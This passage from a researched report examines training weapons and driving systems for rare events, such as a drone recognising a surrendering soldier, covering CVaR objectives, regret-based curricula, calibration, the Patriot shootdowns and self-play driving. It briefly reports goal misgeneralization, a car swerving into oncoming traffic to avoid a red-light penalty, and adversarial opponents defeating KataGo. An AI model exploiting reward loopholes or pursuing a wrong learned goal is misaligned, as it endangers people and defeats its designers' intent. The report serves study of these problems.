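The method also needs a cost that arises often, such as battery use. If a surrender produces a cost in only one patrol in 10,000, the mean and variance of that cost are as hard to estimate as the violation rate. Designers could add smaller costs for warning signs, such as each second that a drone aims at someone whose status is unclear. This relies on a link between those signs and the harm the designers want to prevent.

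### Scoring a policy on its worst episodes

CVaR, or conditional value at risk, changes the objective by averaging only a chosen worst fraction of episodes. Take the worst 1% of patrols. The fast policy's surrenders make up one in 100 of these, and the rest are ordinary patrols worth 1 point, so its average is

0.01 × (−99) + 0.99 × 1 = 0.

The careful policy averages 0.98 over its worst 1%, as it does everywhere, and wins easily with the original loss of 100.

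That calculation uses the true probabilities, but training has to estimate them from batches of episodes. Fewer than 10% of batches of 1,000 patrols contain a surrender. In the rest, the fast policy's ten worst patrols are all ordinary ones worth 1 point, so using CVaR alone makes the fast policy look better than the careful one. Narrowing the fraction makes the estimate noisier. Tangri and Calliess show that the relative variance of a CVaR estimate grows in inverse proportion to the fraction, so moving from the worst 1% to the worst 0.1% multiplies that variance by ten.

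Greenberg and colleagues found another problem, which they call "blindness to success". In their test, a program has to reach a target in a maze. The short path passes a spot where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The long path avoids the guard and is better by CVaR. Standard CVaR training learned from only the worst 5% of each batch of 400 episodes. At times the program took the long path in up to half of its episodes, but these never ranked among the worst 5%, so training discarded them. In most of the episodes it kept, the program had wandered until time ran out. These all had the same score, so the program couldn't learn from them how to do better.

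The remedy, CeSoR, uses a cross-entropy search to make training conditions harder, for example by posting the guard more often. Importance weights correct for the change, so the program practises on rare cases more often without treating them as more likely. Training starts with all episodes and gradually narrows over the first 80% of the run to the worst 5%. A fifth of each batch keeps the original conditions, in case the policy develops new weaknesses. With both the harder conditions and the gradual narrowing, the program learned to take the long path. With only the harder conditions, it still failed to learn from successful episodes, and with only the gradual narrowing, it settled for the short path.

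In a driving test, the car had to follow an erratic lead car that had a 0.2% chance of braking hard at each of 20 moments. CeSoR cut the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse on that measure than training that ignored risk.

The same combination works in theory for the patrol drone. If one patrol in ten includes a surrender, a batch of 1,000 patrols contains about 100 surrenders. Their combined weight is only 0.1, so the fast policy still averages about 0 over the weighted worst 1%, but it now does so in practically every batch.

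*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) adds a calculation to CVaR training so that it learns from every sampled episode, and reports much better use of data than the standard method. But a batch without a surrender still contains no information about surrenders.

### Choosing which scenario comes next

The order of training scenarios also matters. A curriculum starts with easy scenarios and moves to harder ones, because a policy that fails every time gets no information about what works. Greenberg and colleagues began their driving test with 6-second episodes and lengthened them to 30 seconds. A drone's training might start with a man standing in daylight with both hands up, and only later include a man half hidden by smoke.

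Engineers can write a curriculum by hand, or an algorithm can build one from the policy's own results. Prioritised level replay does this by keeping a store of useful scenarios. Its later, more robust version works roughly as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to try a new scenario or replay a stored one.
2. If the scenario is new, run the policy in it without changing the policy, and estimate how much better it could have done. Store the scenario if the estimate is high.
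3. If the scenario is a stored one, run the policy in it, train on the result and update the estimate.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) tested replay on simulated car racing with patches of black ice. The policy learned only from replayed episodes, which were half of the total, so it received half as many updates as one trained on random tracks. Replay overtook random training much earlier when training was measured in updates rather than episodes. Replay, like oversampling, distorts how often events appear in training, so the versions compared here included a correction for how often ice really occurs.

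Regret is the gap between the best achievable result and the policy's own. It is a better guide for choosing training scenarios than a low score alone, because no policy can do well in some scenarios. For example, no sensor can tell the friendly aircraft mentioned earlier from a missile. The best possible policy may do no better there than the current one, in which case the regret is zero. If training always used the scenario with the lowest score, it would keep returning to that aircraft and the policy would learn nothing.

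Nobody knows the best achievable result in advance, so algorithms have to estimate it. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, which uses a second policy for this estimate. A third network designs a scenario, both policies attempt it several times, and the difference between their scores serves as the regret. Training rewards the designer and the second policy for increasing that difference, and the policy under training for reducing it. The designer gets no reward for an impossible scenario, because the second policy fails too. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) describes ACCEL, which combines regret with replay. It makes small edits to stored scenarios with high regret and keeps the edited versions that are still difficult. In the surrender example, an edit might move the man a few metres or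 lower one of his arms.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why regret helps with rare events. In its example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner works almost as well as going to the cheese, so training may produce either habit. A drone could similarly learn to attack people near trenches instead of people who are fighting. In practice, training stops within some margin of the best possible average score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with returns scaled from 0 to 1, a policy with the wrong goal can fall within that margin whenever the fraction of scenarios that would reveal the wrong goal is no larger than the margin. If training stops within 0.001 of the best average, it may still produce the wrong goal when the situation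 that would reveal it arises only once in 10,000 episodes.

They also prove that the problem disappears if training minimises the largest regret from any mix of scenarios. A policy within a given margin of that minimum falls short of the best policy by no more than that margin, however common the revealing scenarios become. The proof assumes that the simulator can produce those scenarios and that the reward is correct in them. If the designers forgot to penalise firing on a surrendering man, the regret for doing so would be zero and the search would miss it. In their experiments on small mazes, policies trained with regret-based methods chose the wrong goal less often than those trained on random mazes, but sometimes still did.

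Much of the latest work tries to estimate regret better. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) argues that existing estimates miss challenging scenarios, and reports better results with a new estimate and a new scenario generator. *TRACED* (2025) instead ranks scenarios by novelty as well as regret, which could keep a search from repeatedly returning to the same condition, such as a low sun. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) extends regret to two-player contests with a method called MAESTRO. These contests are closer to war because their difficulty depends on the opponent as well as the terrain.

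### Keeping what the policy has learned

Replaying stored examples protects a policy against forgetting, as the earlier experiments showed, but it takes time away from new scenarios. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning*, divide practice among three sources:

- the ordinary mix of scenarios;
- scenarios in which the policy has never yet stayed safe;
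- scenarios that it once solved but now handles badly.

The last of these is rehearsal aimed at skills that are slipping, so it spends little time on those that are secure.

Some of the unsolved scenarios may be impossible. To tell which are solvable, So and colleagues train a classifier. One safe run proves that a scenario can be solved, but a crash may only mean that the policy is still poor, so they give proven successes extra weight when training the classifier. In simulated robot tasks, their method stayed safe in over 50% more of the difficult starting conditions than the best existing method.

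These tasks were easier than combat in two ways. The same policy in the same scenario always produced the same result, so one success proved that the policy could handle that scenario, whereas on a battlefield it might be luck. The only goal was also to stay safe, so there was no trade-off between safety and speed.

### Who decides what a mistake costs?

People have to choose the penalty, because no training algorithm supplies it. In the US Army's study of artificial commanders, the researchers set the points for losing a unit, and Tangri and Calliess treat both the cost limit and the permitted rate of violations as inputs. There seems to be no public account of who sets or approves such numbers for a military system in service. By default, engineers choose them and may adjust a penalty until the system performs well. The final figure then reflects how much performance they were willing to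 give up, and perhaps nobody has ever considered it as a judgement about harm.

The written penalty is also only part of the decision. For the patrol drone, the loss above which training prefers the careful policy depends heavily on the objective:

| Training objective | Loss above which the careful policy wins |
|---|---|
| Average over all patrols | 200 |
| Surrenders in one patrol in ten, full weights | 200 |
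| Average over the worst 1% of patrols | 2 |
| Surrenders in one patrol in ten, weights kept above 1/5 | about 1 |
| Surrenders in one patrol in ten, no weights | 0.2 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 0.04 |

A military lawyer couldn't tell from a loss of 100 in the reward file whether the drone had learned to spare surrendering soldiers. The regret figure is so low because the regret objective doesn't account for probability. A system trained on it would slow every patrol by 2% to prevent a trivial, one-in-a-billion mishap.

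A hard constraint makes the decision easier to see because it sets a maximum rate of harm. Article 41 prohibits attacks on people who are recognisably surrendering, but a limit of zero would ground any armed drone with an imperfect classifier. Someone has to choose a limit above zero, and the number of wrongful attacks it allows depends on how often the drones fly. At the rate Zelensky reported, 22,000 missions in three months, a limit of one wrongful attack per 10,000 missions would allow about nine a year, while one per million would allow about one every eleven years.

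## Does practising rare events make a machine see them everywhere?

A recogniser's score for a new image reflects both what the image shows and the base rate, meaning how common surrenders were in training. If surrenders are oversampled until they make up half the training images, the recogniser learns what a surrender looks like, but it also learns that surrenders are more common than they really are. Giving surrender images extra weight has the same effect, because the weights then set the base rate, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) explains. Unless engineers correct for this, the recogniser will report surrenders with far too much confidence.

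### Correcting the base rate

The correction works with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

corrected odds = learned odds × (field odds of the event ÷ training odds of the event)

Suppose a recogniser trained on half surrender and half non-surrender images gives a new image a score of 0.9. The learned odds are 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9, and the training odds are 1. If 1 encounter in 1,000 is a surrender, the field odds are 1 ÷ 999. The corrected odds are 9 ÷ 999, or about 0.009, which is a probability of about 0.9%. The image still raises the probability of surrender about ninefold, from 0.1%.

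Engineers can adjust a trained recogniser's odds to match how often an event really occurs, without retraining it. But *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) limits this method to cases where classes differ only in frequency between training and use, not in how they look. Simulated surrenders that all use the same gesture fail this condition because real surrenders vary, and adjusting the odds won't correct that.

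The field odds also have to come from somewhere. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (2023) estimates them from the classifier's own decisions in use. With two classes, the calculation is

base rate = (share of cases flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

Engineers who know a recogniser's error rates can estimate how common surrenders are from the share of encounters it flags. If it detects 99% of surrenders, raises false alarms on 1% of other encounters and flags 1.098% of all encounters, then 0.1% of encounters are surrenders. But a small mistake about the false-alarm rate can produce a large error in the estimate. If the false-alarm rate is really 1.1%, the recogniser will flag about 1.2% of encounters, and engineers who still assume 1% will estimate that 0.2% of encounters are surrenders, twice the true share.

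*Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) tested a different estimate of this kind, which got worse as the model's probabilities became less reliable but still came much closer to the true frequencies than making no correction. If the model gives an image a surrender probability of zero, even a perfect estimate can't correct it, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero.

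### Setting the threshold

A 0.9% chance of surrender may look like permission to attack. But if a missed surrender is 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, and *p* is the probability of surrender, holding fire is better whenever

1,000 × *p* > 1 × (1 − *p*),

which means whenever *p* is above 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. The corrected 0.9% is well above that, so the system should hold fire although the man is probably still fighting.

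With the weight of 100 used earlier, the threshold would be 0.99% and the drone would attack the same man. If surrenders made up 1 encounter in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, the probability that he was surrendering would rise to 1.8% and the drone would spare him even with a weight of 100. The decision therefore depends on both the weight and the surrender rate. Field records can show how often soldiers surrender, but setting the weight takes a judgement about how bad it is to kill one who has.

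Training on a balanced set can hide the choice of how to weigh a missed surrender against a needless pause. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved that changing the proportion of examples in a training set can have the same effect as changing the decision threshold. Suppose engineers train a system on a set that is half surrenders, don't correct its scores for the real rate of surrender, and have it hold fire at any score above 0.5. If 1 in 1,000 encounters is a surrender, they have in effect treated a missed surrender as 999 times as bad as a needless pause, perhaps without anyone deciding to.

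If the army then moves the drone to a sector where 1 encounter in 50 is a surrender, the same settings make a missed surrender count as only 49 times as bad, although a surrendering man's life is worth no less there. Engineers should therefore set frequency and stakes separately, first correcting the probability and then applying a threshold that commanders and lawyers have agreed. Rebalancing may also fail to produce the intended weight, since Elkan argues that it has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

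### How many alarms would be right?

A low threshold causes more false alarms, and when the event is rare, even a very good recogniser produces many of them. Suppose 100 of 100,000 encounters are surrenders, and the recogniser detects 99% of surrenders and wrongly flags 1% of other encounters. It finds 99 of the surrenders but also flags 999 of the 99,900 other encounters. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 1 in 11, are correct.

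At the agreed weight, the recogniser is still well worth using. Its 999 needless pauses and one missed surrender total 1,999 units, compared with 100,000 for a drone that never pauses. But soldiers under fire will mostly see that ten fighters got away for each man spared, and they may want to switch the recogniser off. Enemies who feign surrender would make that ratio worse.

To make half the alarms right, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1%. It may be easier to have the drone circle round and look again. If the second view is just as accurate and its errors are independent of the first view's, about 98 of the remaining 108 alarms will be right. In practice the errors are less independent, because a man lifting a camouflage net may look from both sides as if he is surrendering.

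### What does practice on hard cases cost in routine use?

Most measurements of this problem come from classifiers trained on tabular data, often medical. Researchers check whether a classifier is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about one in ten of the cases it gives a 10% probability turn out to be positive. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) reviews research on SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of a rare class by blending real ones. In one study it covers, van den Goorbergh and colleagues (2022) found that oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE all made logistic regression strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class. These methods improved the balance between missed cases and false alarms, but only as much as moving the classification threshold did. A later study of 1,566 prediction models built from four health databases also found overestimated risks and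 generally no gain in telling the two classes apart.

For such models, lowering the threshold would have achieved most of what rebalancing did. Simulated surrenders can still help, unlike copies of old examples, because they can include gestures or camera angles that no existing image contains.

Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, measured the damage on five public datasets in which the rare class made up 1.4% to 35% of cases. In the results below, the calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency. The ranking score is the chance that a random rare case scores higher than a random common one.

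| Training data | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.052 | 0.850 |
| Rare examples repeated | 0.064 | 0.863 |
| Artificial rare examples added (SMOTE) | 0.061 | 0.867 |
| Common examples discarded | 0.186 | 0.839 |
| SMOTE, then recalibrated | 0.021 | 0.848 |

Recalibration uses data held back from training to fit a curve that converts the classifier's scores into observed frequencies. It worked well here, but Liu did not recalibrate the models trained on unchanged data, so part of the improvement may not come from undoing the rebalancing. The review also describes simulations by Carriero and colleagues (2025) in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

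Discarding common examples did the most harm in a dataset with only 34 rare cases, where the calibration error rose from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the tiny remaining training set of about 50 cases. He bases that explanation on a control experiment with an equally small set that was also half rare cases, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from the effect of a false base rate.

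Liu also found that the odds correction, which repairs models trained on fewer common examples, did not work for models trained with SMOTE, because the artificial examples had changed what the rare class looked like. Simulated surrenders probably carry the same risk. Recalibrating on real encounters is the natural remedy, but if 1 encounter in 1,000 is a surrender, 10,000 encounters would contain only about ten, which is very few for fitting a calibration curve.

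A policy trained by reward is harder to correct afterwards because it may output only an action, with no probability to adjust. In the driving tests described earlier, the car trained on an even mix of calm and aggressive drivers crashed at junctions nearly three times as often as the car trained on recorded traffic, but got stuck less often.

Mixed training reduced the loss. Adding hard drivers to training in rounds, with weighted rewards, removed all the extra crashes at junctions but only some at roundabouts. There seem to be no similar published figures for combat policies.

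### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army sent Patriot batteries to the invasion of Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, but most of what flew past them was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine ballistic-missile engagements in 30 days, among some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. Patriot missiles destroyed two of those aircraft and killed three airmen. The two shootdowns amount to about one flight in 20,000, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that they were two of the 11 engagements by American units, or 18%. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and helped to investigate the shootdowns.

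The first aircraft was a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF (identification friend or foe) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired in self-defence. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), they had about one minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The difference matters because the British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

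Commanders now wanted a second look before any launch, so they left the system in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby, according to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). In April, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the system was still in automatic mode, one launcher fired once it was ready. The interceptor switched on its own seeker, found no missile and hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports a conflicting account by US Central Command, in which two batteries and a command centre mistook the jet itself for a missile.

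Some of Patriot's faults were in its software. Its rules for recognising anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the British inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known Iraqi threat. Tests had already shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but its developers had not fully fixed this. They had taken its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there is much more that it could misclassify.

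The crews' training made matters worse. Instructors taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at identifying false alarms. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to follow other air traffic. This is the closest parallel to oversampling in this case, since the crews had practised for the rare attack at the expense of tracking ordinary air traffic.

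There were also separate failures of procedure. The rules of engagement let a battery fire in self-defence based on the computer's classification, without a check strong enough to identify a friendly aircraft. The battery that shot down the Tornado could reach its headquarters only by radio relay, because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. Planners had also routed returning aircraft without accounting for the batteries' positions. In the second incident, an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire because of the standby arrangement.

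The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the crew, and better training would not have fixed it. A reply from the IFF would have prevented the attack. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had performed very poorly throughout, as it had in many exercises.

Patriot's software used rules written by engineers, not a learned policy, so no training set gave it a false base rate. The case is evidence of what happens when an army prepares rules and crews for one mix of objects and then uses them where the mix is different. The error can also occur where missiles are common. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes how the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 after Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy over several months. Investigators blamed rushed training and failed equipment.

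After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so the rule protected aircraft but largely gave up the defence against missiles. The Army later added more oversight of firing decisions and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had never practised.

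## Does the training carry over to kinds of event that were not practised?

Like the Patriot crews, a trained machine can fail when events depart from what it has practised, so a good test result means little until one knows how far the test departed from the training. There are three levels:

- A new instance of a practised scenario. The drone has practised surrenders and meets another, with a different man, gesture or light.
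- A new kind of scenario. The drone has practised surrenders but now meets a wounded man lying still, and training never included one.
- An opponent who adapts to the training. An enemy studies the trained drone and searches for something it still gets wrong.

The line between a new instance and a new kind is partly a matter of judgement. A soldier would see a man waving a shirt from a window as another surrender, but it may be a new kind of event for a drone trained only on raised hands. To test whether training carries over to new kinds, engineers have to keep a whole kind of event out of training. Holding back a random tenth of the surrender clips only tests how the drone performs on new instances.

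### Retraining cars on their own failures

In *SPHINX*, Do, Cao and colleagues (2026) retrained four self-driving programs on generated dangerous scenes. Their software examines why a car failed, for example whether it was focusing on the road surface instead of an oncoming vehicle, then generates scenes aimed at that weakness. They compared it with ChatScene and LLM-Attacker, two earlier generators that rely more on a language model's general knowledge of traffic.

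The tests covered five kinds of danger: a car cutting in, a car braking suddenly, a parked car pulling out, a conflict at a junction and a driver going the wrong way. A run counted as a failure if the car committed any infraction. These are the average failure rates:

| Driving program | No retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 78% | 58% | 42% | 14% |
| TransFuser | 69% | 50% | 35% | 12% |
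| TCP | 63% | 46% | 30% | 7% |
| RAP-ResNet | 69% | 47% | 32% | 8% |

Retraining made a large difference. After retraining, DAVE-2, a simple network from 2016, failed far less often than RAP-ResNet, a 2026 design, did without it.

Do and colleagues take this as a sign of strong generalisation, but the test doesn't show that. They pooled test scenes from all three generators, so the SPHINX-trained cars faced some scenes from the generator used to train them. They also didn't leave any kind of danger out of training. At best, the results show that the training carries over to new instances of dangers the cars had practised. A harder test would retrain the cars on four of the dangers and test them on the fifth.

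The test set may also have been small. All 20 success rates behind the SPHINX averages are within one percentage point of 80%, 87%, 93% or 100%, as they would be if there were about 15 test scenes of each kind. That many scenes would be enough to establish a gap as wide as 35% against 12%, but a seven-point difference on one kind of danger could be due to the result of a single scene.

The paper gives no results for routine driving, so it is unknown whether retraining made that worse. In one example, the original car kept accelerating towards a wrong-way driver and braked only at the last moment, while the retrained car braked early and steadily. Braking early might help with other dangers, but it might also make the car brake for harmless traffic, which a test made up entirely of dangerous scenes wouldn't reveal. The extra crashes in the German roundabout tests showed that such drawbacks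 can occur.

### Can broad self-play replace rare scenarios?

Some researchers think a policy can become robust without anyone building rare scenarios for it. They use self-play, in which a policy trains among copies of itself. *TerraZero* (2026), a driving simulator for self-play, describes the result as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves.

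In the best-known example, *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained one policy over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors. They wrote no scenarios and used no recordings of human drivers. Each simulated world contained up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. The researchers varied their behaviour by giving each one its own reward weights, so that some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic.

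They then tested the policy, without further training, in three simulators built by other groups. It beat the best specialised program in each. In nuPlan, which is based on recorded traffic, it had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenarios, and the researchers judged that none was its fault. In Waymax, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and they considered five of them avoidable. The researchers made these judgements themselves, but they published videos of every infraction.

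Most of these tests put the policy on new roads among drivers that followed unfamiliar rules. The third simulator, CARLA, also contains scripted dangers, such as a pedestrian who suddenly runs in front of the car. Training included no scripted events, so the CARLA results are evidence about how the policy handles new kinds of event. About 20% of its infractions there involved pedestrians or cyclists who darted into the road and did not react to the car. The researchers blame the benchmark and argue that preventing these collisions would require drastic overfitting to that one type of scenario.

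The paper's most quoted figure, 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from a much easier test. The researchers reduced the random disturbances and had every vehicle use the same trained policy, set to put safety first. The cars covered over 3 million kilometres per incident, while American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. Human drivers, however, have to share the road with people who drive differently from them, which the cars in this test did not.

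As the policy improved, most of its driving became uneventful and taught it almost nothing, so the training algorithm discarded up to 80% of the samples and kept those where the choice of action had mattered most. This resembles oversampling, except that the algorithm selects moments by how much the policy can learn from them, so nobody has to name the events in advance.

Self-play is harder to apply to surrender. A simulated infantryman who can surrender would learn to do so only if the builders rewarded him for surviving as a prisoner. Even then, he and the drone might settle on a signal that no human soldier uses, such as walking in a circle. *SPACeR* (2025) warns of a similar problem on the road, where policies trained by self-play may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with people. *SHRED* (2026) identifies another gap in the Apple simulation, where pedestrians, cyclists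 and cars all share the same equations of motion and the same way of choosing destinations.

The policy also received the positions and speeds of nearby road users directly, so it never had to recognise anything in an image. For a drone, much of the difficulty of handling a surrender is recognising it in images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) extends the approach to policies that work from images, and reports that performance rises in proportion to the amount of training.

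### What happens among unfamiliar drivers?

More self-play did not always help. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained policies by self-play with the same fixed rewards for every driver. A policy caused almost no collisions when driving among copies of itself, but about ten times as many among drivers that followed simple rules for keeping their distance. The gap did not close during 100 billion training steps, roughly a tenth of the Apple total.

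This is a failure to carry over to a new kind of event, since the roads were ordinary and only the other drivers' behaviour was unfamiliar. The collision counts are better evidence of this failure than the overall scores. In difficult traffic, the policy's score fell from 60 out of 100 among its copies to 47 among the rule-following drivers. But a planner made entirely of rules, which had no training partners to overfit to, also fell, from 29 to 24. That drop is nearly as large proportionally, so some of the policy's decline must come from the traffic being harder.

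A group at the University of Tartu tried to build its own version of the Apple system for use in Tartu. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) reports driving scores of about 30 out of 100 on CARLA's main test routes, where the Apple policy scored 93. The kinds of mistake the Tartu networks made are more informative than their scores. The low scores don't refute Apple's result, because the networks were about a tenth of the size of Apple's and were trained on between 57 and 630 years of driving.

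The better of their two policies was about as good as Apple's at avoiding collisions with vehicles and pedestrians, but it often broke traffic rules. Training did not penalise passing a stop sign, and the cars usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. At red lights, training penalised a car for crossing a line painted across its own lane. In about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. Most of the others arose because CARLA defines running a red light differently from the training simulator.

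A car learns to avoid collisions through self-play because each collision lowers its reward, but it doesn't learn to stop at an empty junction because nothing in the traffic rewards stopping. Sparing a surrendering man is more like stopping at the empty junction. Unless shooting him is penalised, nothing in self-play trains a drone to hold its fire, however many battles it fights against itself.

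### Opponents who adapt: the Go experiments

No driver in these tests was looking for weaknesses in the policy. The board game Go offers a clearer test, because researchers can train an opponent solely to beat one program. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. An opponent trained this way beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent.

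Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. The simplest, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to include positions from the known attack in training. The retrained program never lost to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained a new opponent that won 91% of games against it with a different kind of trick. Training this opponent took about 6% of the computing power used to train the program.

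They then ran nine rounds in which an attacker searched for weaknesses and the program learned to resist. Afterwards, the program lost only a few per cent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. But a new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing power, beat it in 81% of games. Finally, they replaced the type of network, in case the old one was the cause. The new program still lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

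Training worked well against attackers that stayed the same but failed against those that adapted. It still made attacks harder. When the program that had been through the nine rounds searched eight times as many positions before each move, the new opponent's win rate fell from 81% to 4%. But the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program searched far more positions than that.

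Many of the successful attacks were variations on the one the program had already learned to resist. Human players found the differences subtle and the variations no harder to defend against, but the program's defence did not carry over smoothly between them. An enemy may therefore be able to fool a military system with a slightly altered version of an old decoy, even if a soldier would recognise it at once.

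These experiments tested versions of KataGo from 2022 to 2024, so they don't show how a current program would fare. An enemy might also have less access than the researchers' attackers, which could consult the program's network on any position, as often as they liked. An army that captured a working drone might be able to do much the same, but one that only met the drone in combat would get far fewer attempts. On the other hand, an enemy on a battlefield could try many more things than the rules of Go allow.

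In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. An army could therefore retrain its drones fairly quickly against a decoy it had already seen, but would need much more computing to find the next one before the enemy did.

### How airline pilots cope with unexpected emergencies

People also have trouble carrying over what they have practised. In several airline crashes, pilots failed to use skills they had learned in training. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study by Steve Casner, a psychologist at NASA, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They found that pilots handled emergencies well when they came in the familiar form used in training, but poorly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

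The pilots had practised every one of the emergencies, so this was a failure with new instances of familiar kinds of event. Pilots in standard training know what is coming, so they practise the response but hardly practise recognising the problem. A drone's training can have the same gap. If every simulated surrender begins ten seconds after the drone arrives at a trench, the drone may learn to respond to the delay instead of to the man surrendering.

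Dutch researchers later tested a remedy on 20 airline pilots in a simulator in Delft. Every pilot dealt with engine and rudder failures over 14 practice flights in an unfamiliar light aircraft. Half of them knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times in a row. For the others, the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing, and before the first flight in each pair they knew only that something would go wrong.

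In the main test, one engine lost much of its power during take-off from a different airport, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised both failures separately, but they had to work out for themselves how to land with both at once. Those whose training had been unpredictable understood the problem better and performed better. But they had taken longer to identify the failures during practice, so choosing between the two methods by performance in practice might have meant picking the wrong one.

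The pilots also faced a faulty airspeed indicator, which neither group had practised, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The researchers included this test to check that the groups were otherwise similar, and with ten pilots in each it could have missed a small benefit. Still, the benefit they found was for a new combination of practised failures, and there is no sign that it extended to a new kind of failure.

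### Which features of training predict transfer?

Variety in training has the best support. The Delft experiment is the clearest evidence, because both groups practised the same types of failure the same number of times, but it was small and its subjects were people. It also changed variety and predictability together, so we can't tell which helped.

The most direct evidence for machines comes from Sisask and colleagues at Tartu, who randomly varied how strongly each simulated car responded to steering and acceleration, without giving the policy the amount of variation. Policies trained without this variation made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars handle differently, though they give no figures for that comparison. Distelzweig and colleagues credit Apple's varied reward weights with making its policy robust among unfamiliar drivers, but they did not retrain the Apple system without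 varying the weights.

The amount of training also matters, though apparently only when the training is varied. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that their policy mastered many difficult manoeuvres, such as merging from a blocked lane, only after 90 million to 1.6 billion kilometres. In another system, trained with uniform drivers, 100 billion steps did not narrow the gap among unfamiliar drivers. The two systems differed in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

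Combining a learned policy with written rules also helped. Distelzweig and colleagues built a planner that follows rules in ordinary traffic and switches to the learned policy when every rule-based option would make the vehicle crash, leave the road or get stuck. The combined planner outscored the learned policy alone in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was difficult traffic made up of copies of the learned policy, the only setting where overfitting to those copies was an advantage.

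SPHINX suggests that aiming scenarios at a policy's diagnosed weaknesses works better than generating plausible dangers, but only for new instances of those dangers. For surrender, the evidence favours varying everything that doesn't define the event, including the performer, the gesture, the timing and what happened just before. Engineers could then leave one gesture out of training, such as waving a cloth from a window, to test whether the drone still recognises it as surrender.

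No one has yet shown that any feature of training protects a machine against an opponent who adapts. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against many more attacks, or using methods that train a population of different opponents. They also suggest letting the program keep learning while the attacker does, which for an army would mean updating its drones during the war.

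## Does it carry over from simulation to real operations?

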